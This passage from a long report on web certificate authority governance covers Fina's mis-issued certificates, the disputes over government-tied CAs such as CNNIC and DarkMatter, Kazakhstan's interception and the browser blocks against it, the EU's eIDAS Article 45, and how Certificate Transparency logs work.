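Also on September 3, Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told Mozilla's mailing list about three of the certificates that were still valid. Ben Wilson replied that Fina had never been in Mozilla's program but that the list could host the discussion. He encouraged Fina to file an incident report. By the next evening, other readers had found a certificate for the address 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle. They had also found certificates for private network addresses, which no CA may certify, and for domain names containing spaces.

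Fina's final count was 13 certificates, apparently Cloudflare's twelve and the one for 2.2.2.2. Perincic conceded that Fina had issued certificates without linting, an automated check for errors in a certificate's contents. Fina had struggled to integrate the check with its software in the way it thought the rules required. Linting would probably have caught the spaces and private addresses, but probably not 1.1.1.1. That is a valid public address, and Fina's error was failing to check who controlled it.

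Fina introduced linting in December 2025 and removed the special treatment of test certificates from its CPS. At the request of Croatia's supervisory body, it also hired an auditor that had never examined it before. In February 2026 Fina sent Microsoft a link to the new auditor's letter.

### Would public review have kept Fina out?

The case somewhat supports the suspicion that closed review admits weaker CAs. The clause on test certificates was in Fina's CPS for six years. A reviewer who compared the CPS with the Baseline Requirements, as Mozilla's reviewers do, would have had a good chance of noticing the clause. Outsiders on a mailing list found several other kinds of error in about a day. One commenter on Fina's ticket asked how Microsoft had reviewed and approved the CA, and whether Microsoft could publish the material. Nobody from Microsoft answered on the ticket.

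But Fina added the clause in 2019. If Microsoft admitted Fina before then, no review of the application could have found the problem, and the failure would have been in supervising Fina afterward. Public review can also miss such problems, as when Mozilla overlooked the contradiction in CommScope's CPS. And Apple, which also reviews applications privately, did not have Fina in its store.

Fina's absence from the other lists also does not show that those programs judged it more strictly, because it may never have applied. Wilson said only that it had never been in Mozilla's program.

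One case cannot show whether CAs admitted in private make more serious errors than CAs admitted after public discussion. That would require comparing error rates across many CAs of both kinds, and until 2026 the public record was a poor basis for doing so. Mozilla and Google required CAs in their programs to report incidents publicly, but Microsoft was only introducing such a rule in 2026, so errors at CAs that only Microsoft trusted were more likely to go unreported. Outsiders found Fina's certificates because Fina had chosen to log them.

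### Reasons for keeping the review private

Speed is a weak reason for keeping reviews private. A new CA can wait up to two years for Mozilla, but the public discussion takes only six weeks of that. Hollenback acknowledged that Apple's review can also take significant time, and Google promises no date even though it keeps its deliberations private. Microsoft has stopped accepting new CAs.

Legal risk is a better reason for secrecy. A rejected CA loses access to a large part of its market, and written reasons would give it something to challenge in court. A CA's complaint about Ryan Hurst's early meetings had already made Microsoft's lawyers cautious. An investigation of an applicant's owners may also turn up allegations about named people that Microsoft cannot prove. Yet Mozilla, which also reserves the right to refuse a CA without explanation, publishes the questions, the answers and its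 findings. Legal risk can justify withholding an unproven allegation or the reasons for a refusal, but it seems a weaker reason to keep the rest of the file secret.

Applicants may also be more candid about their security if competitors and attackers cannot read what they say. When the CCADB proposed that audit statements disclose how auditors choose their samples, Trevoli Ponds-White of Amazon's CA worried that some of the information was competitively sensitive. Apple proposed that members have a detailed report on their internal controls available to give Apple on request, but it does not want the reports published. Mozilla will also keep its version of the report confidential.

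This argument applies to the details of a CA's defenses, but not to its CPS, which is already public, or to errors in certificates that anyone can look up. Google's approach to incidents in 2020 shows that a program can protect sensitive details for a time without keeping the whole matter secret. Sleevi asked CAs to report unfixed weaknesses to Google privately, but each report had to say when the CA would make the weakness public.

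## Deciding on applicants tied to governments

A CA can belong to a government and still be in the root stores. Firefox accepts certificates from Spain's national mint and, for Turkish domains only, from a CA run by the Turkish state. Fina, which issued the certificates for 1.1.1.1, belongs to the Croatian state. Any count of CAs tied to governments would depend on which ties qualify. The Swedish state was the largest shareholder in TeliaSonera, a telecom company with a CA in Mozilla's program. DarkMatter was a private security company, but it ran the national CA of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Root programs have had to decide which of these ties make a CA unsafe.

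Governments have reasons to intercept traffic that a company selling certificates does not. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, count governments among the chief threats online because of their rivalries with one another. A government CA also has less to lose from misbehaving than a commercial CA, which can lose its business.

Root programs have judged CAs tied to governments on their audits, separation from intelligence work, record and likely value to users. The programs have weighed these factors differently from case to case.

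### France and India: keeping the root but limiting it

In December 2013 Google discovered unauthorized certificates for several of its domains. They had been issued under a browser-trusted root certificate belonging to ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency. ANSSI found that an intermediate certificate under its root had been used in a device that inspected encrypted traffic on a private government network. The agency said the users knew about the inspection, and blamed human error. Google blocked the intermediate but kept the root. It limited ANSSI in Chrome to .fr and the domains of French overseas territories, and Mozilla added a similar limit to its software.

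In July 2014 Google found more unauthorized certificates for its domains, this time from India's National Informatics Centre (NIC), the government's technology agency. NIC held intermediates under a root run by India's regulator of CAs. The regulator revoked the intermediates and reported that a break-in at NIC had produced four false certificates. Google knew of others, so it concluded that the extent of the breach was unknown. It kept the Indian root but limited it in Chrome to seven Indian domains, including gov.in. Firefox users were not exposed because Mozilla's store did not include the root.

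### How a name constraint works

Google's limits were name constraints, which restrict a CA to certain domains. The browser compares every domain in a website's certificate with the permitted list and rejects the certificate if any falls outside it. Under a limit to .fr, ANSSI could vouch for a French tax office's website but not for google.com. A CA that signs an intermediate certificate for another organization can write the constraint into it. Roots are already on people's devices, so a browser maker usually writes the limit into its own software.

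Limiting a government's root to its country's domain protects connections to foreign services, even for people inside the country. With its root limited to .fr, the French state could not use it to read anyone's Gmail. But visitors to .fr sites would still have to trust ANSSI.

Constraints also make a CA less useful to its customers. In 2016 DarkMatter received three intermediates limited to the UAE's domain, .ae. The limit contained a formatting error, and DarkMatter also found that many organizations in the UAE used .com or .org addresses. In 2017 it received replacements without any constraint, which let it issue certificates for any site in the world, according to messages in *DarkMatter Concerns*, a discussion that Thayer (2019) opened on Mozilla's mailing list.

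### CNNIC: admitted despite warnings

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that manages the .cn domain, applied to Mozilla in 2009. Participants in the public discussion cited reports that it had helped intercept web traffic and supplied malware to others, including its government. Kathleen Wilson approved CNNIC anyway, because nobody had shown that it had broken Mozilla's policy.

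In March 2015 Google again found unauthorized certificates for its domains. CNNIC, a Chinese certificate authority, had given an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings, an intermediate certificate that could issue certificates for any website. MCS put it in a firewall that intercepted encrypted traffic. Google removed CNNIC's roots from Chrome, and Mozilla stopped accepting new certificates from CNNIC. Both held that CNNIC had given this power to a company unfit to have it.

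The firewall did much the same thing as the French device, yet ANSSI stayed in the root programs. CNNIC had been more careless, since it gave the intermediate certificate to an outside company in another country. But limiting CNNIC to .cn domains would have prevented the certificates for Google just as well, so the danger to Google's users does not by itself explain the harsher penalty.

Wilson later called the case an important lesson, saying on Thayer's thread that applying the policy rigidly had left users at risk. The facts only partly support that lesson. Critics had warned about surveillance by the Chinese state, but the failure came from careless delegation to an Egyptian firm. Wilson had also approved a new root for TeliaSonera over objections to its other business practices. By 2019 that CA had run into compliance problems, as many do, but Mozilla considered none of them serious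 enough for removal.

### DarkMatter: press reports without proof of mis-issuance

DarkMatter asked Mozilla in December 2017 to include four roots, two for its own business and two for the UAE's national system. Firefox already accepted DarkMatter's certificates through intermediates signed by QuoVadis, a CA that DigiCert later bought. QuoVadis had operated these intermediates until November 2017, when DarkMatter took control of them.

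On January 30, 2019, Reuters reported that DarkMatter had housed Project Raven, a unit that hacked for the UAE government. *Firefox maker fears DarkMatter 'misuse' of browser for hacking*, a Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld, describes the unit as a team, made up largely of former US intelligence officials, that broke into the accounts of human rights activists, journalists and officials of rival governments. Former members said that many DarkMatter executives did not know about the unit, which worked from a converted mansion away from headquarters. DarkMatter denied conducting the operations and said it worked only on defense.

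Wayne Thayer, who managed Mozilla's CA policy, opened the discussion three weeks later. He had no direct evidence that DarkMatter had misused a certificate, but wrote that "misuse is likely to occur, if it has not already." The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that DarkMatter had a business interest in defeating encryption because governments hired it to spy.

DarkMatter had passed two yearly audits, but within minutes of Thayer's message a commenter, Corey Bonnell, reported a technical fault. The Baseline Requirements called for serial numbers containing at least 64 bits from a random number generator, which makes a certificate harder to forge. Serial numbers must be positive, and in a 64-bit number the first bit gives the sign. DarkMatter's software drew 64 random bits and discarded every result that began with a 1. This left 2^63 possible numbers instead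 of 2^64. All 23 certificates that Bonnell checked began with a 0, which would happen by chance about once in 8.4 million cases.

DarkMatter replied that it had followed the text, since each number contained 64 bits of the generator's output. It accepted the stricter reading after Ryan Sleevi cited earlier discussions in the CA/Browser Forum and on Mozilla's list that had settled on it. Google then reported the same fault in its own certificates. The error was therefore little evidence of DarkMatter's intentions, and Thayer later set it aside. But it showed that even a rule containing an exact number could depend on an interpretation that a newcomer could not easily learn.

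### Should Mozilla have applied its rules as written?

Matthew Hardeman, a software developer whose industry relied on Mozilla's list, made many of the arguments for DarkMatter on Thayer's thread. He could not recall Mozilla refusing a CA mainly on subjective grounds, and thought doing so would invite charges of favoritism. He argued that DarkMatter could already vouch for any site through QuoVadis, so admitting it would add little risk and would let Mozilla supervise it directly. He added that DarkMatter had applied under its own name, when a company with bad intentions could have hidden its owners or quietly bought a small CA.

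Hardeman pointed to two precedents. The investment firm Francisco Partners had owned both NSO Group, a spyware maker, and the CA now called Sectigo. Symantec had run a CA while owning Blue Coat, which sold equipment for inspecting encrypted traffic. Mozilla had not removed either CA for those ties.

Sleevi answered that Mozilla's program had always relied on judgment. Its policy allowed it to refuse a CA at its discretion, and audits rest on an auditor's opinion. Mozilla also did not expel every CA that broke a rule, so it was already judging which violations mattered. Sleevi then argued that the precedents differed from DarkMatter's case. Sectigo and NSO had shared an investor but operated as separate businesses, and Symantec had given assurances that Blue Coat had no access to the CA's keys. DarkMatter's denials, in contrast, were worded so carefully that readers could interpret them in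 more than one way. Hardeman doubted that assurances or a separate legal entity would stop a dishonest owner, a doubt that weakens Sleevi's distinction and DarkMatter's defense equally.

Sleevi still saw a cost in refusing DarkMatter. Other root programs might take the decision as permission to use subjective criteria without Mozilla's openness.

Another participant compared Mozilla to someone guaranteeing a large loan, who should refuse unless very sure of the borrower. Kathleen Wilson adopted the comparison and wrote that it could have led her to reject CNNIC. By this standard, an applicant has to earn Mozilla's confidence, and Mozilla can refuse without proving wrongdoing. That suits a request for new roots, because a mistaken refusal does users little harm while a mistaken admission exposes all of them. It is less convincing for the intermediates, because DarkMatter's customers already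 relied on them.

### The decision and the appeal

Thayer announced his decision on July 9, 2019, after more than four months of discussion. He recommended that Mozilla refuse the roots and block DarkMatter's six existing intermediates. Wilson agreed.

Thayer's decision rested first on four press articles, which he called independent, extensively sourced and published years apart. That somewhat overstated their independence, since two came from The Intercept and three of the four appeared in 2019. But Reuters had interviewed former members of the unit and seen internal documents, so DarkMatter's side was wrong to say that it merely repeated the 2016 article.

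Thayer's second reason was that Faisal Al Bannai controlled both DarkMatter and DigitalTrust, the company to which DarkMatter was moving its CA. DarkMatter said the CA was a separate legal entity, but Thayer was not satisfied that the two companies could operate independently.

Thayer gave no weight to the benefits of admitting DarkMatter. In 2018 Mozilla had changed its policy from weighing benefits against risks to considering the risks to typical users. The change made refusal easier to justify, because DarkMatter could not offset suspicion by showing that people in the UAE needed a local CA.

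Mozilla did offer a compromise. DigitalTrust could sell certificates as a managed subordinate, meaning an established CA would keep the private keys and check who controlled each domain. This arrangement would have prevented DigitalTrust from issuing a false certificate on its own, and its customers could still have used .com addresses. It would also have left the UAE dependent on another company's CA.

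The companies appealed, and Mozilla's technical leadership committee upheld the decision in February 2020. Rescorla (2020), in *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal*, explained that the committee would overrule Thayer only if the decision was clearly wrong or the process seriously flawed. The committee found it reasonable to believe the news organizations over the company, and called audits "a floor, not a ceiling." It did not consider a claim that Mozilla had broken antitrust law because it thought that was outside its role. Given this standard of review, the appeal did not establish whether the allegations were true.

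### The charge of Western bias

DigitalTrust accused Mozilla of bias against the UAE. It argued that Mozilla had invented a standard for one applicant, and that applying it evenly would mean removing many CAs that worked with governments or belonged to groups with other cybersecurity businesses. It also argued that the refusal would force the UAE to rely on another country or a commercial CA to protect its citizens. Mozilla executives acknowledged that rejecting an applicant because of media reports was unprecedented, according to Claims Journal's *Mozilla Blocks UAE Bid to Become an Internet Security Guardian* (2019).

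Some arguments against DarkMatter depended on its nationality. Alex Gaynor, writing from a Mozilla address but in a personal capacity, said that American intelligence agencies answered to law and elected leaders, while the UAE was an autocratic monarchy. Nick Lamb replied that US officials had tortured prisoners without facing trial, and that internet users needed protection from both governments. Jakob Bohm noted that Mozilla did not trust the US government's CA either.

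The committee answered that Mozilla's policy protects users and gives no state a right to its own root. People in the UAE could still get certificates from other CAs, and DigitalTrust could become a managed subordinate. This addressed access to certificates but not DigitalTrust's complaint about control, because an American organization had still decided that a foreign country's national CA could operate only under another company's supervision.

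On the evidence, DarkMatter's alleged conduct explains the refusal better than its nationality does. Mozilla did not object to a UAE company selling certificates, and few applicants had faced such detailed reports of hacking journalists and activists. In 2022 Mozilla also acted against TrustCor, a CA with reported ties to an American surveillance contractor. The complaint about uneven treatment is stronger, because before 2019 Mozilla had accepted assurances from an American company, Symantec, in a somewhat similar situation, and it had no published standard for what kind of separation would be enough.

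DigitalTrust had demanded that Mozilla publish its new standard and apply it to everyone. Kathleen Wilson's 2023 draft criteria, which included entries on surveillance companies, partly met this demand. Thayer warned in a comment on the draft that no list could cover every situation and suggested saying explicitly that Mozilla could refuse a CA for other reasons, and Wilson added a sentence to that effect.

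## When a government tries to override the list: Kazakhstan, Russia and the European Union

DarkMatter appealed through Mozilla's procedure and lost. A government that dislikes a root program's decision can also bypass it. Kazakhstan told its people to install a state root certificate themselves, Russia relied on domestic browsers to accept one, and the European Union passed a law requiring browsers to recognize certain certificates.

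### Kazakhstan applies to Mozilla

In November 2015, Kazakhstan changed its communications law to require internet providers to use a "national security certificate" for all traffic to or from foreign destinations. *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020) says the aim was to let the government decrypt that traffic. Kazakhtelecom, the largest state-owned provider, announced that it would comply, but the plan collapsed after several organizations sued.

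At about the same time, the government asked Mozilla to include its root. Wouters (2016), in *Nation State MITM CA's*, asked Mozilla's mailing list whether Firefox should instead reject Kazakhstan's certificates even for users who wanted to trust them. ("MITM" stands for man in the middle, the usual name for this kind of interception.)

Peter Bowen, another participant, noticed that the applicant had not yet had an audit. He also doubted that it could ever pass one honestly, because every CA must check that whoever requests a certificate controls the domain, and a government that makes its own certificate for google.com to read Gmail cannot have done that. Mozilla's Gervase Markham called asking for the audit "the lowest-effort way to punt". Jakob Bohm suggested trusting the root only for government sites under gov.kz, so that people could still pay their taxes online. Google had limited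 the French and Indian roots in a similar way.

Mozilla never had to decide on that idea, because its ordinary audit rule was enough to turn down both requests. Kathleen Wilson asked for the audits, public documents and an account of any subordinate CAs. A follow-up application, which seifullina_a filed as *Add Root Certification Authority of the Republic of Kazakhstan (root.gov.kz)*, still named no auditor. It cited a survey in which 57.14% supported adding the root to browsers and 42.86% did not, percentages that could have come from as few as seven responses. With CNNIC and DarkMatter, Mozilla had to decide how much weight to give suspicions about the applicant.

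### How interception with an installed root works

Mozilla's refusal kept the root off Firefox's default list, but users can add roots themselves. Employers add them to inspect staff traffic, antivirus programs add them to scan downloads, and developers use them for testing. Once a user has installed a root, the browser will normally accept it for any website.

On July 17, 2019, the government instructed Kazakh internet providers to tell customers to install a root called Qaznet Trust Network on every device. A text message from the provider Tele2 warned of "problems while accessing certain Internet resources" without it. For a customer who obeyed and then opened Facebook, the interception worked like this:

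1. The browser asked to connect to facebook.com. It sent the site's name unencrypted, as browsers normally do at the start of a connection.
2. Equipment on Kazakhtelecom's network read the name, recognized it as a target and stopped the browser from connecting directly.
3. The equipment opened its own connection to the real server and collected the real certificate.
4. It made a forged certificate with the same names but a different public key. An intermediate under the Qaznet root signed the forgery.
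5. The browser followed the chain to the root the customer had installed, accepted the forgery and displayed the usual lock icon.
6. The equipment decrypted everything the customer sent, could read or change it, and encrypted it again for Facebook. It did the same with the replies.

Customers without the root got an error. Most of the targeted sites used a setting that stops browsers from letting people click past such errors, so these customers could not open those sites at all.

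Firefox's list of the keys it expects from certain sites did not help, because by default the browser ignores that list when a certificate chain leads to a root the user has installed. The forged certificates also created a new risk, because until July 19 they used 1,024-bit keys, which Sundara Raman and colleagues thought many other governments could probably break.

### Measuring the interception

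The equipment intercepted connections in both directions, so researchers could test it from abroad. A computer in North America could connect to an unrelated server in Kazakhstan, ask for facebook.com, and see whether a forged certificate came back. Testing from abroad also spared people in Kazakhstan the legal risk of running the tests.

Sundara Raman and colleagues identified 6,736 servers in Kazakhstan with valid certificates. The equipment forged certificates only for servers that had valid ones. On July 22, the researchers received forged certificates when connecting to 459 of the servers, or about 7%. From a rented machine inside the country, they received forged certificates for 1,598, or 24%. All the affected connections passed through Kazakhtelecom's network.

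These percentages depended on whether the route to each server crossed the equipment, which is probably why they changed so much with the starting point. They describe servers, so they don't show how many people were affected or how many installed the root. The researchers asked some of the targeted services how many users were affected, but none could share data.

To find the targets, the team requested each of the 10,000 most popular domains through the affected servers. Only 37 triggered a forged certificate. Google owned 20 of them, including Gmail and YouTube, while Facebook and the Russian company Mail.Ru owned seven each. Twitter was among the other three. Tests every ten minutes showed that the system paused for four days in late July and shut down on August 7.

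According to Global Voices, Kazakhstan's prosecutor general said the certificate protected people from illicit content and cyberattacks and that the state guaranteed their privacy. The researchers suspected surveillance because most of the targets were social media and communication services.

Censorship is also a plausible motive. A provider cannot see which page of an encrypted site someone is reading, so it cannot block one page without blocking the whole site. OONI's *Kazakhstan*, a 2024 study by a group that collects censorship tests from volunteers, reports that providers blocked all of vice.com after a court objected to particular Vice News pages about the Islamic State. Interception would have let them block only those pages. But as a commenter on Mozilla's bug tracker pointed out, censorship doesn't explain why the equipment targeted email. Whatever the government intended, the equipment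 could capture passwords and private messages. The researchers found no altered pages, though they could not rule out selective changes.

### Should a browser overrule its user?

The day after the interception began, a Firefox user posting as u643384 asked Mozilla, in *MITM on all HTTPS traffic in Kazakhstan*, to reject the root even on devices where the owner had installed it. Blocking it this way would go further than keeping a CA off the default list. Eric Mill, who took part in the 2016 discussion, had believed Mozilla blocked only certificates that browsers would otherwise accept by default, and he thought that limit was sensible. Thayer read that discussion as leaning against a block.

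Opponents feared that a block would leave people worse off. Peter Gutmann had predicted in 2016 that nearly everyone would switch to any browser that still reached Facebook. Matthew Hardeman, who had defended DarkMatter earlier in 2019, thought the government might release its own version of an existing browser and fail to keep it secure, which would expose people to criminals as well as to the state. The user who had asked for the block replied that Russia had already tried a national browser, Sputnik, and that nobody had installed it.

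Some participants preferred a permanent on-screen warning. A commenter from Kazakhstan replied that most people, especially the elderly, would not pay enough attention to it. Corey Bonnell added that the warning would come too late, because the browser would already have sent the interceptor the cookies that keep a user logged in. This is a strong objection, because even a user who understood the warning could not take the cookies back.

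Mozilla and Google blocked the Kazakh government's root certificate on August 21, 2019, and Apple did the same in Safari, according to EFF. Mozilla's *Protecting our Users in Kazakhstan* justified overruling users because they had no "meaningful choice" about installing the certificate. Google's *Protecting Chrome users in Kazakhstan* (2019) accepted that companies may use installed roots to monitor their own networks, but rejected using them to intercept traffic on the public internet.

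The block came two weeks after the interception stopped, so it cannot have caused the shutdown. The government called the program a successful pilot and said the program might return. After the block, the government could resume interception only by persuading people to install a different root.

### New roots, new blocks

In December 2020, the Kazakh government tried again to intercept encrypted traffic. During a cybersecurity exercise, people received messages telling them to install a certificate to keep access to foreign sites. An official from the State Technical Service, the agency behind the applications to Mozilla, acknowledged that the system used interception and said that about 70% of traffic was encrypted and the state could not find prohibited content in it any other way. This time Microsoft joined Mozilla, Apple and Google in blocking the root, as Erwin and Wilson (2020) announced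 in *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan*.

A government can make a new root in minutes, and Kazakhstan kept doing so. In January 2021, Mozilla (2021) labeled an entry in its blocklist, OneCRL, "Kazakhstan MITM (#4)". The numbering reached 10 in early 2024, after theuser filed the report *Add New Kazakhstan Root Certificate to OneCRL*. Another root followed that September, and keeler (2024) wrote in *add another Kazakhstan MITM root to OneCRL (September 2024)*, "Looks like they regenerated it again."

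Each replacement takes the government more work than it takes Mozilla, because Mozilla adds one entry to a list while the government has to get people to install the new root. OONI found that interception continued on at least 19 networks between 2021 and 2024, but the targets had changed. The 14 domains it identified included Russian and Kyrgyz news sites, a file-sharing site and Pinterest, but none that belonged to Google or Facebook.

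The operators also let their certificates lapse. Each intermediate certificate was valid for only 75 days, and from November 2021 to August 2023 they had no valid one in use. Even people who had installed the root got errors on the targeted sites. OONI did not know why the certificates lapsed, but suggested a faulty renewal process as one possibility. During those months, the system crudely blocked the sites it targeted. That may have suited the government when the target was a news site it wanted to suppress, but blocking Gmail this way would have disrupted businesses and officials who need it.

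### Russia: a state root for sites that lost their certificates

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, sanctions led foreign CAs to stop renewing certificates for Russian banks and other organizations. The banks risked losing online customers as their certificates expired. In March, Russia's digital ministry set up a state root and offered Russian organizations free certificates.

Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge do not include the root by default. Two Russian browsers, Yandex Browser and Atom, accept it. Yandex said it would accept the root only for sites on a published list, a limit that works much like a name constraint.

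Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, moved to the state certificates later in 2022. It told customers to use a Russian browser or install the root on their devices. The second option is riskier because a root installed without limits would allow the kind of interception Kazakhstan carried out.

The state root does not seem to have displaced foreign CAs. Azevedo and colleagues found that Russian CAs of all kinds had a 0.2% share. That figure probably understates the root's importance, because one large bank can have more users than thousands of small sites. But the low share suggests that most Russian sites can still get certificates that every browser accepts, and so have little reason to switch.

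### The European Union: a legal duty to recognize certificates

The European Union tried to bind the browser makers themselves. Its 2014 regulation on electronic identification, eIDAS, created qualified website certificates, which state the legal identity of the organization behind a site. National authorities supervise the CAs that issue them and put approved ones on an official list. Browser makers did not have to give these certificates any special treatment, but in June 2021 the European Commission proposed to change this in Article 45 of a revised regulation.

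The final text, Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, requires browsers to recognize and support qualified certificates and to display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way. Small companies are exempt for their first five years of providing a browser. The regulation also rules out any mandatory requirements for these certificates beyond its own.

In November 2023, shortly before negotiators reached a deal, more than 300 researchers signed an open letter against the draft. Mozilla, Cloudflare and the Linux Foundation were among the signatories of a separate industry letter. They worried that the word "recognize" might require browsers to accept qualified certificates for encrypted connections. Any EU member state could then have approved a CA able to vouch for any website in the world. Browser makers could not have imposed stricter security rules on that CA, and might have needed a government's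 agreement to remove it.

Supporters of the article appealed to digital sovereignty. They objected that a few American companies decided which European CAs the public could rely on, and wanted European law to govern the matter. DigitalTrust had made a similar complaint about control on behalf of the UAE. The complaint has some merit, since a CA that Chrome rejects cannot appeal to a public authority within Google's process. Supporters also pointed out that qualified CAs undergo audits and public supervision. Supervision is a weaker answer to the security concern, because Fina also had a national supervisor, yet outsiders exposed its false certificates for 1.1.1.1.

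The compromise left the duty in place but narrowed its likely meaning. The regulation's preamble says browser makers remain free to protect web traffic with the technology they consider most appropriate. In a statement published with the regulation, the Commission said it understood Article 45 not to restrict how browsers set up encrypted connections or authenticate the keys. On this reading, a browser can use its own root store to secure the connection and the qualified certificate only to show who owns the site. ETSI, a European standards body, has described a design that uses two certificates in this way.

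A new Article 45a covers emergencies. A browser maker with substantiated concerns about the security of a certificate may take measures against it, but must inform the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificate keep its qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end those measures.

The regulation has been in force since May 2024. The preamble and the Commission's statement help interpret the article, but they do not bind a court as the article does, so a judge could still read "recognize" more broadly. Google's 2026 policy for Chrome still leaves the choice of CAs for encrypted connections to Google.

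### What each government could force

Kazakhstan controlled the network but not the browsers. It could cut people off from Gmail, but it could read their mail only if they installed its root certificate and their browsers accepted it. It mattered that the major browser makers acted together, because people could have switched to any popular browser that still accepted the root. Kazakhstan was also a small market, so banning Chrome and Firefox would have hurt its own economy far more than Google or Mozilla.

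Russia had domestic browsers that people used, so it could keep a bank's website working without Google's consent, but it could not get ordinary copies of Chrome to accept its certificates, in Russia or abroad. This is an inconvenience for a bank with mostly Russian customers, but a company that sells to foreigners still needs a foreign CA.

Mueller describes states as participants in the web's system of trust, not its rulers. This fits Kazakhstan and Russia better than the European Union, which can legislate for companies that depend on its market. Browser makers could not respond to Article 45 by blocking a certificate, so they had to argue over its wording before it became law. They kept control of encrypted connections, at least on the Commission's reading, but they must now justify to a public authority any action against a qualified certificate.

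## Making members' work visible: Certificate Transparency

A root program cannot watch the CAs it has admitted issue certificates, and yearly audits cover only samples and procedures. Certificate Transparency (CT) lets outsiders inspect the certificates themselves in public logs that nobody can edit without detection.

Ben Laurie and Adam Langley, two Google engineers, proposed Certificate Transparency in November 2011 in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*. They wanted to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for a CA to issue a certificate for a domain without the owner's knowledge. In August of that year, an attacker had used a false certificate from the Dutch CA DigiNotar to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Laurie opens his later account of the project, *Certificate Transparency*, with this case.

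Chrome already had a defense called pinning, a built-in list of the keys it would accept for certain domains. Langley ruled out pinning as a long-term solution when he announced the plan in *Certificate Transparency* (ImperialViolet, 2011). A browser maker can keep such a list for a few large sites but hardly for the whole web.

### How a log proves what it contains

Publishing a list of certificates is easier than stopping the list's operator from later deleting an embarrassing entry or showing different lists to different people. CT logs rely on hash functions to prevent this, as signatures do. They use SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows how to make two files that give the same string.

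A log arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom level combines two hashes below it. With eight certificates, the tree has 15 hashes:

| Level | Hashes | What the log hashes to get them |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 | Each certificate |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 | Two neighboring hashes from the bottom level, joined |
| Fours | h1234, h5678 | Two neighboring pair hashes, joined |
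| Top | T8 | h1234 and h5678, joined |

Engineers call T8 the root hash, though it is unrelated to root certificates. The log's operator signs and publishes T8, which commits the operator to all eight certificates and their order. Altering certificate 3, for example, would change h3, and therefore h34, h1234 and T8.

Suppose a website's owner has certificate 3 and the signed top hash, and wants to know whether the certificate is in the log. The log supplies an inclusion proof consisting of h4, h12 and h5678. The owner then does four calculations:

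1. Hash certificate 3 to get h3.
2. Join h3 to h4 and hash the result to get h34.
3. Join h12 to h34 and hash the result to get h1234.
4. Join h1234 to h5678, hash the result and compare it with T8.

If the strings match, certificate 3 is in the tree. The owner never needs to see the other seven certificates.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only added entries. Suppose someone saved the top hash, T6, when the log held six certificates. The log now holds eight, and it supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The checker joins and hashes h1234 and h56, which should give T6. The checker then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, and combines h1234 with h5678, which should give the current top hash, T8. If the operator had replaced certificate 2 in the meantime, h1234 would be different, and no single value of h1234 could produce both T6 and T8.

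Proofs stay short as the log grows, because doubling the number of certificates adds only one level to the tree and one hash to an inclusion proof. In a log of eight (2^3) certificates, the proof for certificate 3 needs three hashes. A log of about two billion entries fits in a tree with 31 levels above the bottom, since 2^31 is 2,147,483,648. Its inclusion proofs need at most 31 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 992 bytes, while the bottom level of hashes alone would take about 64 gigabytes. A consistency proof can need one more hash than an inclusion proof, according to the technical specification, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013).

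### A promise in place of a proof

In the 2011 proposal, each certificate was to come with its own proof that it was in the log. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, this would have delayed certificate sales, because a log cannot produce the proof until it has built the tree that includes the certificate. If the log built one tree a day, a customer would wait half a day on average.

The specification therefore requires the log to return only a signed timestamp at once, as a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* describes how a CA obtains one. After checking that the customer controls the domain, the CA makes a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a marker that causes browsers to reject it. Without this step there would be a deadlock, because the certificate must contain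 the timestamps and the logs must receive the certificate before issuing them. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs, puts their timestamps into the final certificate and signs it, so the customer's server needs no changes.

A CA is responsible for a mis-issued precertificate even if it never issues the final certificate. Laurie and colleagues treat the precertificate as a binding statement of intent, so mis-issuing one is equivalent to mis-issuing the certificate. They also require the log to keep the whole chain up to a root, so that the CA cannot avoid blame by submitting only part of it.

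When someone visits the site, the browser checks the logs' signatures on the timestamps but does not normally ask for an inclusion proof. Keeler (2025) wrote in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* that Firefox can skip "the complicated Merkle tree stuff" and treat the timestamps as additional signatures. A dishonest log could therefore sign a timestamp, leave the certificate out of its tree, and still pass the browser's check. To expose the log, someone would have to see the timestamp and demand the proof. Browsers could demand it themselves, but each request would reveal to the log's operator which site the user was visiting.

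Keeler, who works on Firefox, largely accepted an earlier criticism that the design is complicated for the security it provides in practice, but still considered it useful. On Keeler's thread, Pierre Barre, who had written log software, suggested improving the design by having logs check one another. A certificate usually carries timestamps from two or three logs, so any log that receives it could check whether the others had really included it. Anyone hiding a false certificate would then have to keep it from every honest log.

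### How logging became compulsory

The 2013 specification did not force CAs to log certificates. According to its abstract, browsers would eventually refuse certificates that were not in a log, "effectively forcing" CAs to log them.

Google first required logging for extended-validation certificates, for which the CA also verifies the organization behind the site. From 2015, Chrome required each new one to be in at least two logs, one run by Google and one by somebody else, as Korzhitskii and Carlsson recount. From June 2016, Chrome also rejected new certificates from Symantec, a CA with a record of errors, if they weren't logged, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*. That October, Google announced that it wanted the rule to cover every CA. Sleevi (2017), in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, postponed the date for this change to give other browsers better support.

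The final rule covered all certificates issued after April 30, 2018. Visitors to a site with an unlogged certificate would see a full-page warning, and images or scripts from such a site would fail to load, according to an announcement quoted in *Certificate Transparency and HTTPS* (Seifried, 2018). Apple followed with a requirement for certificates issued after October 15, 2018, according to *Apple Program Updates* (Spann and Basile, 2018). Mozilla did not enforce logging in desktop Firefox until February 2025. Firefox for Android followed with version 145, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*.

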